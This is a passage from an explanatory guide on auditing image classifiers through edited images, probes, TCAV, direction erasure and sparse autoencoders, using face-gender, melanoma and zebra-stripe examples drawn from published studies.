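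Human ratings don't fully solve that problem, because the directions for different attributes overlap. When the researchers shortened hair along the direction *n*ⱼ, the faces also became more masculine. They therefore replaced each *n*ⱼ with a direction *v*ⱼ that satisfies *n*ₖ · *v*ⱼ = 0 for every other attribute *k*. Adding *t* × *v*ⱼ to *z* changes the prediction for attribute *k* by *t* × (*n*ₖ · *v*ⱼ), which is zero.

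For example, suppose a face is described by only two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the model for hair length is 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂ while the model for femininity is *z*₂ alone. The original direction for hair is (0.8, 0.6). One step along it raises predicted hair length by 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but also raises predicted femininity by 0.6. Subtracting the overlap with femininity leaves (0.8, 0). Raising *z*₁ by 1.25 and leaving *z*₂ alone then raises predicted hair length by 1 without changing predicted femininity.

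This keeps only the predictions constant, and only for the listed attributes. The face can still change in ways that a linear model misses, and unlisted attributes can change too.

### One thousand grids of eight faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the new directions to make 1,000 grids of related faces. Each grid started from a random face, which they moved to a neutral value of each attribute under test. They then generated every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders, which gave eight faces per grid. The longer hair was only medium length.

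Five people rated each of the 8,000 images for each of the seven attributes and for realism. Including those for the first 5,000 faces, the researchers collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, for about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The raters agreed fairly well, with a typical standard deviation of about a tenth of the scale. The researchers used these ratings, not the intended attributes, as the ground truth, so a face meant to be a woman's counted as a man's if people saw a man.

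They then removed faces that looked fake and faces whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713. For the main comparison with parliamentary photographs, which show only adults, they also removed children and teenagers. That left 5,335.

The pruning removed individual images instead of whole grids. If each image independently had a 71% chance of surviving, only about 7% of the grids would still have all eight faces, and about half of the pairs that differ only in hair length would be intact. The results therefore compare groups of similar faces instead of averaging paired differences. A tester who repeats the study could analyse the intact pairs separately.

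The researchers tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers that they had trained, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. They left out commercial services because companies can change them without notice.

On the parliamentary photographs, both classifiers made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the generated faces, they again made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair. Hair length made almost no difference for men. Among faces of the same gender and hair length, skin tone had no consistent effect.

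The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a mistake from all the rated attributes together:

log(odds of a mistake) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the face has a certain property, such as short hair, and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient of 0.7 would roughly double the odds of an error, raising an error rate of 5% to about 9.5%. Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender and hair length. Make-up and age also had significant effects. The coefficients for skin tone were the smallest and were negligible.

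In this equation, hair length has the same effect on the log odds for women and men, although the group comparison showed an effect only for women. The researchers acknowledge that the attributes don't act independently. An interaction term between hair length and gender would fit their results better.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, most of the mistakes were on women, while the total number of mistakes was lowest at a threshold of 0.8. The average change in the "woman" score would not have depended on the choice of threshold.

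### Why the cropped photographs gave a different answer

In the generated faces, hair length mattered and skin tone did not, but Muthukumar and colleagues still found a gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women after cropping out the hair. Both results can be right, because a classifier can rely on hair and also have a second weakness, unrelated to hair, that would remain after cropping.

That weakness may not be a response to skin tone, because the dark-skinned and light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs may also differ in age, make-up, lighting and facial features. The grids were designed to change skin tone while keeping these roughly constant. Muthukumar and colleagues had also found only a small average change in the score after lightening the skin in their photographs. Another difference between the two groups could explain the remaining gap, but neither study identifies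 one.

The generator may also have made the skin-tone comparison too easy. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that it tended to produce white faces, because its training photographs were skewed towards them. It may leave other features unchanged when it darkens the skin. A classifier that is less accurate on faces with features common among African women could then do well on the darkened faces and badly on photographs of real women. The experiment is decent evidence that skin tone alone has little effect on these two classifiers, but it doesn't show that they are equally accurate for all ethnic groups.

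### Beards and earrings

The generator often added a beard when the researchers tried to lengthen a man's hair, perhaps because many of the long-haired men in its training photographs had one. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the beards are a likely reason longer hair did not cause more mistakes on men. A beard makes a face easier to recognise as male, so it could cancel the effect of the hair. The result for men is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers ignore men's hair. Because people had rated facial hair, a tester could repeat the comparison using only clean-shaven men.

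Earrings are a harder problem because nobody had rated the images for them. When the researchers changed an image of a dark-skinned man to show a dark-skinned woman, the generator tended to add earrings. They warn that a gender classifier might use the earrings to classify dark-skinned women with unusually high accuracy.

This matters most for the finding about skin tone. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 12% of dark-skinned women and 8% of light-skinned women when nobody wears earrings. If the generator adds earrings mainly to the dark-skinned women, and this reduces their error rate to 8%, the experiment will show no effect of skin tone. There is no evidence that this happened, but the regression could not have corrected for it.

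Once someone notices such a side effect, the tester can fix it fairly easily by having people rate the images for earrings, adding earrings to the regression, and making the other directions independent of earrings. To catch side effects early, a few people can list every difference they see in a sample of pairs before the tester decides which attributes people will rate.

### Training the editor together with the classifier

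A general-purpose editor may be unable to draw the details that a classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with StylEx, which trains a new GAN for each classifier. One network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, and another rebuilds the photograph from that list and the classifier's output. Training penalises the rebuilt photograph for looking fake, differing from the original or changing the classifier's output. The last penalty pushes the GAN to reproduce details that affect the classifier's output, even tiny ones.

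StylEx then searches for influential attributes. It raises and lowers each of the numbers that control the picture's style and records the average change in the classifier's output. It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which adjusting that number changed the output enough, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards any number that raises the output both when increased and when decreased.

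The researchers counted how many of 1,000 images changed label after edits to at most ten attributes, with and without the special training.

| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
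| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

The special training made little difference for faces, but edits to retinas didn't work without it. The ordinary GAN produced only healthy-looking retinas, so its edits never changed the classifier's output. A tester who relied on it might have concluded that the classifier doesn't use signs of disease. Testers should check that the editor can produce an attribute before concluding that the attribute has no effect.

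Lang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the edits. Participants watched short animations and matched those that changed the same attribute in 92–98% of cases, depending on the classifier. Other participants described the most prominent change in a few words, and all of them used "glasses" for the age classifier's most influential attribute. These results show that the edits have a recognisable main effect, but they don't rule out smaller changes elsewhere in the picture, because participants were not asked about those.

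The percentages in the table also don't measure reliance on any single attribute, because they allow up to ten changes at once. To measure that, a tester would edit one attribute alone, in images that weren't used in the search.

A GAN trained to match the classifier's scores might learn to make changes that affect the score but are invisible to people. A sensible check is to make the same visible change with an editor that wasn't trained with the classifier.

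### Edits from written instructions

Many newer editors accept written instructions. They are usually diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by text. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses one in a method called DiffEx, which doesn't need a new generator for each classifier. A vision-language model first lists attributes for the kind of image being studied, from general ones (beard) to specific ones (goatee). DiffEx edits the general attributes into sample pictures, keeps the attributes that produce the highest average classifier scores, and then does the same with their subtypes.

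DiffEx ranked stripes as the most influential attribute for a classifier of wild cat species. It also found that adding a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier much more likely to predict "dog", possibly because dogs wore collars more often in the training photographs.

The result about stripes is close to the zebra example, but it is weak evidence. Kazimi and colleagues leave wild cats out of their table of average score changes, which covers faces, birds, leaves and retinas. They also asked 50 people to rate the edits, but only for faces and birds. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the face edits 3.7 and the bird edits 3.4 for showing the intended change, and gave both 3.2 for leaving everything else alone. The researchers conclude that the edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum, which is generous for a score just above the middle of the scale. They list unintended changes as a limitation.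 An editor that adds stripes to a lion may also make its face more like a tiger's.

In a second study, 35 people chose which of four attributes best described an edit. They were right 88% of the time with DiffEx and 77% with StylEx. However, only the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method makes cleaner edits.

The researchers define an attribute's influence as the average *size* of the change in the classifier's output, whether up or down. This is also a problem, because an edit that randomly raises or lowers the score by 0.10 would have an influence of 0.10 even though its average effect is zero. Testers should keep the sign of each difference and report the result of a control edit, such as a slight change to the background.

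DiffEx also edits attributes in combination. For one face, changing the lip colour or adding a hairband barely changed a perceived-age classifier's score, but doing both made the classifier clearly more likely to classify the person as young. Editing attributes one at a time, like hiding them one at a time, can therefore understate how much a classifier relies on them.

### Asking physicians what changed

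Sometimes nobody can list the attributes in advance, or only an expert can recognise them. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues faced this problem in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), when they audited five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps.

For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on each of two image collections. From a single photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant. The researchers compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so that any general trace of the generator would appear in both.

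Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing the classifier's scores. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every attribute that differed. For all five classifiers, the most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most of the pairs. Darker pigmentation usually pushed the classifier towards "malignant", and dermatologists also read it as a sign of malignancy. The one exception was ModelDerm on close-up images taken through a magnifying instrument, a type of image it had never been trained on.

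The dermatologists also found differences in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, which may be spurious cues.

How often an attribute differed is only a rough guide to how strongly a classifier relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this frequency also depends on how many images the attribute could apply to, which changes the generator tends to make, and what the dermatologists can see. A change too subtle for them to notice could still change the score a lot.

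The researchers kept only the pairs whose two images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. This is reasonable for listing what could move the score, but the average difference in score can't measure reliance, because every remaining pair was selected for having a difference. Several attributes could also change in the same pair. To find out how much colour balance matters by itself, a tester would have to change it alone and keep all the pairs that pass a visual check, regardless of how the classifier scores them.

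### Two accurate classifiers with different cues

Edited images can also reveal differences between classifiers with similar accuracy. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) compared two networks that detect whether a person wears glasses. One was a ResNet-50 with 99.70% accuracy. The other, SWAG, was a vision transformer with 99.17% accuracy, of which only a small final part was trained for the task.

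The researchers generated faces from 88 random seeds. For each face, they found the style settings, or channels, to which the classifier was most sensitive and changed them one at a time. An edit counted as influential if it lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compared the pictures before and after editing and judged whether the glasses or something else had changed.

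| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential edits that changed the glasses | 329 | 55 |
| Influential edits that changed something else | 86 | 113 |
| Share of influential channels that control the glasses | 0.65 | 0.41 |

About 79% of the influential edits for ResNet-50 concerned the glasses, compared with 33% for SWAG. Among spurious cues, ResNet-50 responded to eyebrow height, clothing and frame style, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting.

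The exact figures are less certain than this contrast. The table includes only channels that were influential for more than one face, which excludes about a quarter of the influential edits for ResNet-50 and two-thirds of those for SWAG. The relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number of channels kept (104 against 94 for ResNet-50, and 95 against 60 for SWAG), so some channels seem to be in both groups. The figures also count influential edits and do not measure how much each attribute changes the score on average.

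An edit to the eyebrows could also slightly alter the upper edge of the glasses. Chen and colleagues accept that their generator can't separate attributes perfectly. If the vision-language model didn't detect a small change to the frames, the edit would count as spurious even though the classifier was responding to the glasses. The researchers compared several such models' judgements with people's and found that deciding what an edit had changed was harder than deciding whether the final picture showed glasses.

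They suggest that SWAG relied more on incidental cues because its main layers could not adapt to the task. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design and earlier training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

### An unstriped zebra and a striped horse

None of these studies tests a zebra classifier, and a zebra is harder to edit than a person with long hair. The editor has to remove the stripes from the entire coat, including the face, legs and mane, while preserving the build, ears, upright mane, pose, shading and background. The new coat needs a colour, and plain brown is itself a cue for horses, so it is safer to make white, grey and brown versions. To make a striped horse, the editor has to add stripes that follow the curves of the body while leaving the animal recognisable as a horse.

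An image-editing model trained on ordinary photographs has had almost no examples of zebras without stripes, because nearly every plain animal of that shape in its training data was a horse or a donkey. When a tester uses it to remove a zebra's stripes, it may also flatten the mane, change the shape of the head and replace the savanna with a paddock.

An edit that changes more than the stripes can make a classifier seem to rely on stripes more than it does. With the invented scores from the first section, removing only the stripes lowers the "zebra" score by 0.55, but turning the zebra into a plain horse lowers it by 0.93, and the tester would attribute the whole drop to stripes. The horse edit could lower the score just as much in a classifier that ignored stripes and used only the animal's build. An edit that leaves faint stripes behind can hide a classifier's reliance on them.

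The method of independent directions is unlikely to solve this. It needs rated examples in which stripes and species vary separately, and a generator trained on photographs produces hardly any. The linear models for "striped" and "zebra" would have almost the same weights, so subtracting their overlap would leave almost no direction for changing stripes alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues note more generally that GANs have difficulty producing images unlike their training images.

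A more promising approach is to mark the animal's outline, let the editor change only the pixels inside it, and copy everything outside from the original. This protects the background and most of the outline, though the editor can still alter the face or the mane. A 3D model of a zebra whose coat can be swapped would give nearly complete control, but computer-generated pictures may be unnatural in other ways that affect the classifier.

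Edited images need to be checked for unintended changes as well as realism. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones, which is good evidence that the images look natural. But if an edit meant to remove a zebra's stripes produced a realistic horse, the image would pass the same test even though the edit had failed. People who know the animals should check whether the edited one still has a zebra's head, mane and build. A vision-language model is a poor substitute because such models tend to describe what an object usually looks like.

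Control edits can catch some of the remaining problems. If the same editor changes a brown horse to grey, the "zebra" score should hardly change. The tester can also give a horse bold spots with the same contrast as the stripes. If the spots raise the score as much as the stripes do, the classifier is probably responding to any strong pattern.

Many of the edits will fail, and those that succeed may not be typical. If only 60 of 500 edited zebras pass, and most of those 60 stand side-on in good light, the average effect describes zebras photographed that way. The tester should report how many edits failed and compare the original photographs of the failures with those of the successes.

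## Looking for the attribute inside the network

A zebra without stripes is hard to photograph or draw. A tester who can read the network's activations can instead find the part of them that corresponds to stripes and change that. This requires a copy of the network, so it doesn't work for a commercial service that returns only scores. It also replaces the problem of editing a picture cleanly with the problem of isolating stripes from everything else that thousands of activations represent.

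### Training a probe

To train a linear probe for stripes, the tester picks a layer, runs striped and plain pictures through the network and records the list of activations *a* for each. The probe has one weight for every activation and predicts "striped" if

*w* · *a* + *b* > 0.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* but leaves the network alone, and the tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new pictures.

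High accuracy shows only that the layer encodes stripes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this information may be left over from earlier processing and never used by a later layer.

Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too simple to detect the attribute. A small neural network can find patterns that a linear probe misses. However, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a large probe may learn the task by itself, so its accuracy reveals little about the network. A large enough probe could, for example, learn to recognise stripes from raw pixels. Training the same probe on the pixels, and on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, shows how much the trained network adds.

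Some attributes are also harder to detect than the category they are supposed to explain. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues trained linear probes for the objects, parts, colours and other concepts in a widely used collection. They measured performance with normalized average precision, which allows a fair comparison between common and rare labels. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene types that researchers use them to explain. The bathroom scene scored 43.3%, and the five concepts that one method used to explain it scored between 9.6% (screen door) and 39.9% (toilet).

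Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a category only with concepts that are easier to learn than the category itself. If toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms, for example, they doubt that a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets. This is a sensible precaution, but a network can combine several weak cues into a strong one, so a concept that is hard to learn may still contribute to the category's score.

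### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to test whether an attribute encoded in a layer affects the score. For stripes and zebras, it works as follows.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a comparison set of random pictures. In one of their experiments, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets at one layer. Its weights, rescaled to a length of 1, are the concept activation vector *v*, which points from the activations of ordinary pictures towards those of striped ones.

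3. For each zebra photograph *x*, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction *v*.

4. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

5. Repeat all this with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the result if it is no different from what a meaningless direction would give.

The third step uses a directional derivative. If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score, then the sensitivity to stripes is

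*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The score here is the logit, the raw number that the network computes before converting it to the range from 0 to 1. The fourth step is then

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

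Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then *S* = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. If the gradient for another is (0.5, −1), then *S* = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Only the first photograph counts, because its *S* is positive.

For the last step, Kim and colleagues used a *t*-test to check whether the scores from the repeated runs differ from 0.5, the score they expect from a meaningless direction. One can also train vectors to separate random pictures from other random pictures and use their average score as the baseline, which may not be exactly 0.5. Both methods guard against an unlucky choice of comparison pictures, but neither can reveal a problem with the striped pictures, because every run uses the same ones.

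### Stripes, dots and captions

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two standard image classifiers. They found that "striped" was important for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. The method also connected aprons with women, although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the significance test, and "striped" was consistently the most important of the vectors that passed.

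This experiment used relative vectors. The comparison set for stripes contained pictures with other patterns instead of random pictures. The resulting vector points from other patterns towards stripes, so the result shows that stripes raise the zebra score more than dots do, but it doesn't compare stripes with the mane or the build.

To check the method against a known answer, the researchers built a training set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written on each picture. They trained four networks on versions of this set, each with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random ones, from none to all. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture.

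All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks did much worse at judging whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

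This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two very different cues. But the known answer is only approximate, because a network that keeps its accuracy without captions may still use them when they are present. A caption at the bottom of a picture is also much easier to separate from a cab than stripes are from a zebra.

### Counting signs

The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the derivatives. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.9, whether each derivative is 10 or 0.0001. The TCAV score can even be high when moving towards stripes lowers the zebra score on average. If 90 photographs have a derivative of 0.001 and the other ten have −0.5, the TCAV score is still 0.9, but the average derivative is −0.049.

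Goyal and colleagues trained gender classifiers on CelebA pictures, chosen so that blonde hair was more common among women than men, to varying degrees. They then compared TCAV with estimates of the actual effect of blonde hair on the classifiers' scores. To estimate this effect, they changed the hair colour in the test pictures with StarGAN, an image editor, and averaged the change in score.

| Blonde women in training | Blonde men in training | Score difference in unedited photographs | Effect of editing the hair | TCAV score |
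|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The effect of editing is more than twice as large in the third row as in the second, but the TCAV score hardly changes. The score difference in unedited photographs is also too large in every row, because blonde and dark-haired people differ in more than hair color. StarGAN may alter more than the hair, so its estimates aren't exact, although a second image generator gave similar estimates.

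A TCAV score isn't meant to be an effect size, so it would be unfair to call 0.95 an overestimate of 0.18. The more serious error is a high score for an attribute that has no effect, as in the experiment with coloured bars. Even when colour and orientation were only weakly correlated, with 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones red, TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76. This is probably because red bars were more often horizontal, so the direction for "red" also pointed towards "horizontal", which the classifier did use.

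Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivatives as well as their sign. The simplest way to do this is to report the average of *S*(*x*) next to the TCAV score. To put the average on a meaningful scale, the tester can multiply it by the typical distance between striped and plain animals along *v*. This accounts for the size of the effect, but it doesn't help if *v* encodes something other than stripes.

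### Which pictures define "striped"

The vector depends heavily on the pictures used to find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 scene classifier, once with pictures from the ADE20k collection and once with pictures from the Pascal collection. They compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was below 0.09, and the similarity for "rock" was −0.02.

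The probes worked well in both collections, so bad training alone doesn't explain this. Many directions can separate the same pictures. Suppose all striped pictures have the activations (1, 1) and all plain ones have (0, 0). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, even though they are at right angles. If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, −1), the derivative is 1 along the first direction and −1 along the second. We would conclude from a TCAV test that stripes always raise the zebra score or always lower it, depending on which direction the probe learned.

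Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the resulting TCAV scores, so their experiment doesn't show how often the test's conclusion would change. They suspect the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They recommend choosing pictures similar to those the classifier was trained on. A tester can also split the striped pictures into two random halves and train a vector on each. If the two vectors point in different directions, there are too few pictures.

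The comparison pictures matter as much as the striped ones. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma and looked for vectors that represent medical signs such as irregular streaks. With random skin pictures for comparison, the probes were 50–65% accurate, hardly better than guessing. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Probes for possible confounders, such as a ruler next to the lesion, were 80–90% accurate.

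Random pictures would be a particularly bad comparison set in a test of hair length. A probe that has to separate long-haired women from cars and landscapes will find a direction for "person" or "woman". The long-haired and short-haired examples should both include women and men, in equal proportions. The striped examples should include shirts, fish and awnings, because a vector trained on zebra photographs will point towards zebras, and the zebra score will rise in that direction.

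Someone can also deliberately choose misleading examples. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) showed that carefully altering the example pictures, without changing the classifier, can make TCAV report that stripes are unimportant for zebras, or that polka dots are important. An auditor should therefore collect the examples independently rather than accept them from the company whose classifier they are examining.

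### Layers, locations and entangled concepts

The result can also depend on which layer the tester chooses. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for "striped" at several layers of a ResNet-50. The probes were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, so all of those layers encoded stripes. In a late layer, TCAV indicated that stripes raise the scores for tiger and leopard, but in earlier layers it indicated that these scores were not sensitive to stripes.

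To see how common such disagreements are, the researchers calculated a consistency score for each combination of concept and category:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers where the TCAV score is above the random baseline − 0.5)|.

The result is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of the baseline, 0.5 if three of four are above it, and 0 if two of four are. For 16 concepts and six categories in ResNet-50, the average was 0.868, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. Most verdicts therefore don't depend on the layer, and a tester can identify those that do by checking several layers. The researchers suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, it would be wrong to report only the layer with the most convincing result.

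Another problem is that a vector can represent several concepts at once. Nicolson and colleagues made Elements, a dataset of simple coloured and patterned shapes, and trained networks on different versions of it. One class, "striped triangles", did not depend on colour. When the colours and shapes varied independently, only "stripes" and "triangle" got high TCAV scores in several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" got a high score too.

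The researchers argue that the second network was probably not using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, whatever the colour. So it didn't need red, but red might still have raised its scores. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the scores would show whether it did.

A tester who has vectors for both concepts can easily detect this kind of entanglement, because the vectors will have a high cosine similarity. The similarity between the vectors for red and triangle rose as the two concepts occurred together more often. When they always occurred together, it was almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept. Vectors for different colours were negatively related, so "red" partly meant "not blue". Before interpreting a score for long hair, a tester should compare its vector with those for make-up, age and gender.

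*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies the same measure to CelebA, finds attributes whose vectors are highly similar, and then adjusts the vectors to make them closer to perpendicular. This approach is similar to Balakrishnan and colleagues' use of independent directions to edit faces, and has the same weaknesses.

A vector can also depend on where the attribute appears. When all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, Nicolson and colleagues got a vector for "stripes on the left". In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, activations are arranged in a grid that roughly matches the picture, so the tester can map the size of the vector's weights at each position. An uneven map for stripes means that the examples need more variety. For hair length, some unevenness is expected because hair is always near the top of a portrait, but large weights at the mouth would suggest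 that the vector also encodes lipstick.

### Erasing a direction

A derivative describes what would happen after a tiny change. To measure the effect of removing stripes altogether, the tester can erase the direction from the activations and let the rest of the network finish its calculation:

*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v*.

The new activations have no component along *v*. Suppose *v* is again (0.8, 0.6) and a zebra photograph has activations *a* = (3, 1). Then *v* · *a* = 3.0, and the altered activations are (3 − 2.4, 1 − 1.8) = (0.6, −0.8). If the zebra score is twice the first activation minus the second, it falls from 5.0 to 2.0. Multiplying the derivative along *v*, which was 1.0, by the photograph's 3.0 units of "stripes" gives the same drop of 3.0. In a real network, where the score isn't a simple weighted sum of the activations, the derivative and the erasure can give quite different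 results.

Setting the component to its average value for plain animals is often safer than setting it to zero, because zero doesn't necessarily mean "no stripes". Using the average also helps keep the altered activations close to some that the network normally produces.

Erasure measures a change in score, so it tests whether the classifier uses stripes, not just whether it encodes them, but the result depends on how well *v* isolates stripes. If *v* also points towards an upright mane, the drop in score includes the effect of the mane. Three checks help. First, a new probe trained on the altered activations should no longer detect stripes. If it does, stripes were encoded in more than one direction, and the first erasure may understate how much the classifier relies on them. Second, erasing a random direction, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, should have much less effect.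 Third, scores unrelated to stripes should stay the same.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) includes a check of this last kind. The method rewrites CLIP's representation of a picture as a weighted combination of a few named concepts. The researchers set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for the faces in CelebA. Classifiers then became worse at detecting glasses but still recognised gender, so the information about glasses was fairly separate from the information about gender. A test of hair length would set the weight for "long hair" to zero and check the "woman" score.

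An attribute often has no single direction to erase. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a network's activations for image patches into concepts and looks for those associated with a spurious cue. On the standard Waterbirds test, the cue is in the background and easy to locate. On CelebA, the cue was gender, and no single concept correlated strongly with it. The information was spread across several parts of the face, including dark hair and the eyes. Suppressing the whole set of concepts raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points in the group where the classifier did worst. This is good evidence that the classifier had been using the concepts together, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

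### Switching off a unit

A tester can also switch off a single unit instead of a direction, by setting the unit's activation to zero or to its average. This is simple, but the tester first has to know what the unit responds to, and the labels meant to describe this are unreliable. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of their scene classifier using the ADE20k dataset and then Pascal, 60 of them got very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

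Many units respond to several unrelated things. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have units by assigning concepts to overlapping combinations of units. Switching off one unit therefore disturbs many concepts slightly and may remove none of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to undo this overlap. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, in this case the activations of the classifier. A sparse autoencoder does so through a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given picture. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded 768 activations into between 6,144 and 24,576 features. The standard design calculates the features *z* from the activations *a*, and then an approximation *â* from the features:

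*z* = ReLU(*W*₁(*a* − *c*) + *b*)

*â* = *W*₂*z* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the lists *b* and *c* to make

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reproduction, and the second penalises having many active features. Another design simply keeps the *k* largest features and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*₂ is a direction in the original activations, so the autoencoder describes every picture as a sum of a few directions plus an error. Nobody has to supply examples of stripes. The hope is that one of the directions will turn out to mean "striped".

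To find an attribute inside the network, researchers usually look at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly. This can mislead in a vision transformer, because its layers pass information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested which patches of a picture are needed to activate a feature in CLIP by adding patches back a few at a time. Patches chosen by tracing the feature's activation back to the picture restored that activation much better than the patches where the feature was most active. A feature that is active on a zebra's coat might therefore depend partly on the surrounding grass.

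Automatic measures of whether a feature has a clear meaning aren't much help at present. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several common ones, such as how sparse the features are and how similar the pictures that activate them most strongly look. It also introduced a measure in which one language model guesses a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, and another uses that guess to predict where the feature will be active. None of the established measures correlated with one another or with the new one. A tester should instead check the supposed stripe feature against labelled pictures. The feature should be active for striped shirts and striped horses, and inactive for plain horses and for the grassland behind a zebra.

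### What happens to the score when a feature is removed

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses that the researcher has to test by changing them. To test whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras, the researcher sets the stripe feature to zero, rebuilds the activations and compares the new zebra score with the original.

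The comparison has to allow for the autoencoder's own errors. In tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, an autoencoder that kept only the 64 largest features lost 17% of the variation in CLIP's activations. A classifier that received its output changed its answer for 7% of ImageNet pictures, even with no features removed. Their own design lost 0.2% of the variation and changed 0.5% of the answers, but about a quarter of its features were active for a typical picture. To correct for these errors, the tester can compare scores with and without the feature using the rebuilt activations both times, or add the autoencoder's error back in each case.

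Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measured effects on the score for CLIP models. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 features, of which at most 64 are active for any picture. Removing every feature in turn from every picture would take too long, so they estimated the effect from the derivative:

effect of feature *j* ≈ *z*ⱼ × (∂ score / ∂ *z*ⱼ).

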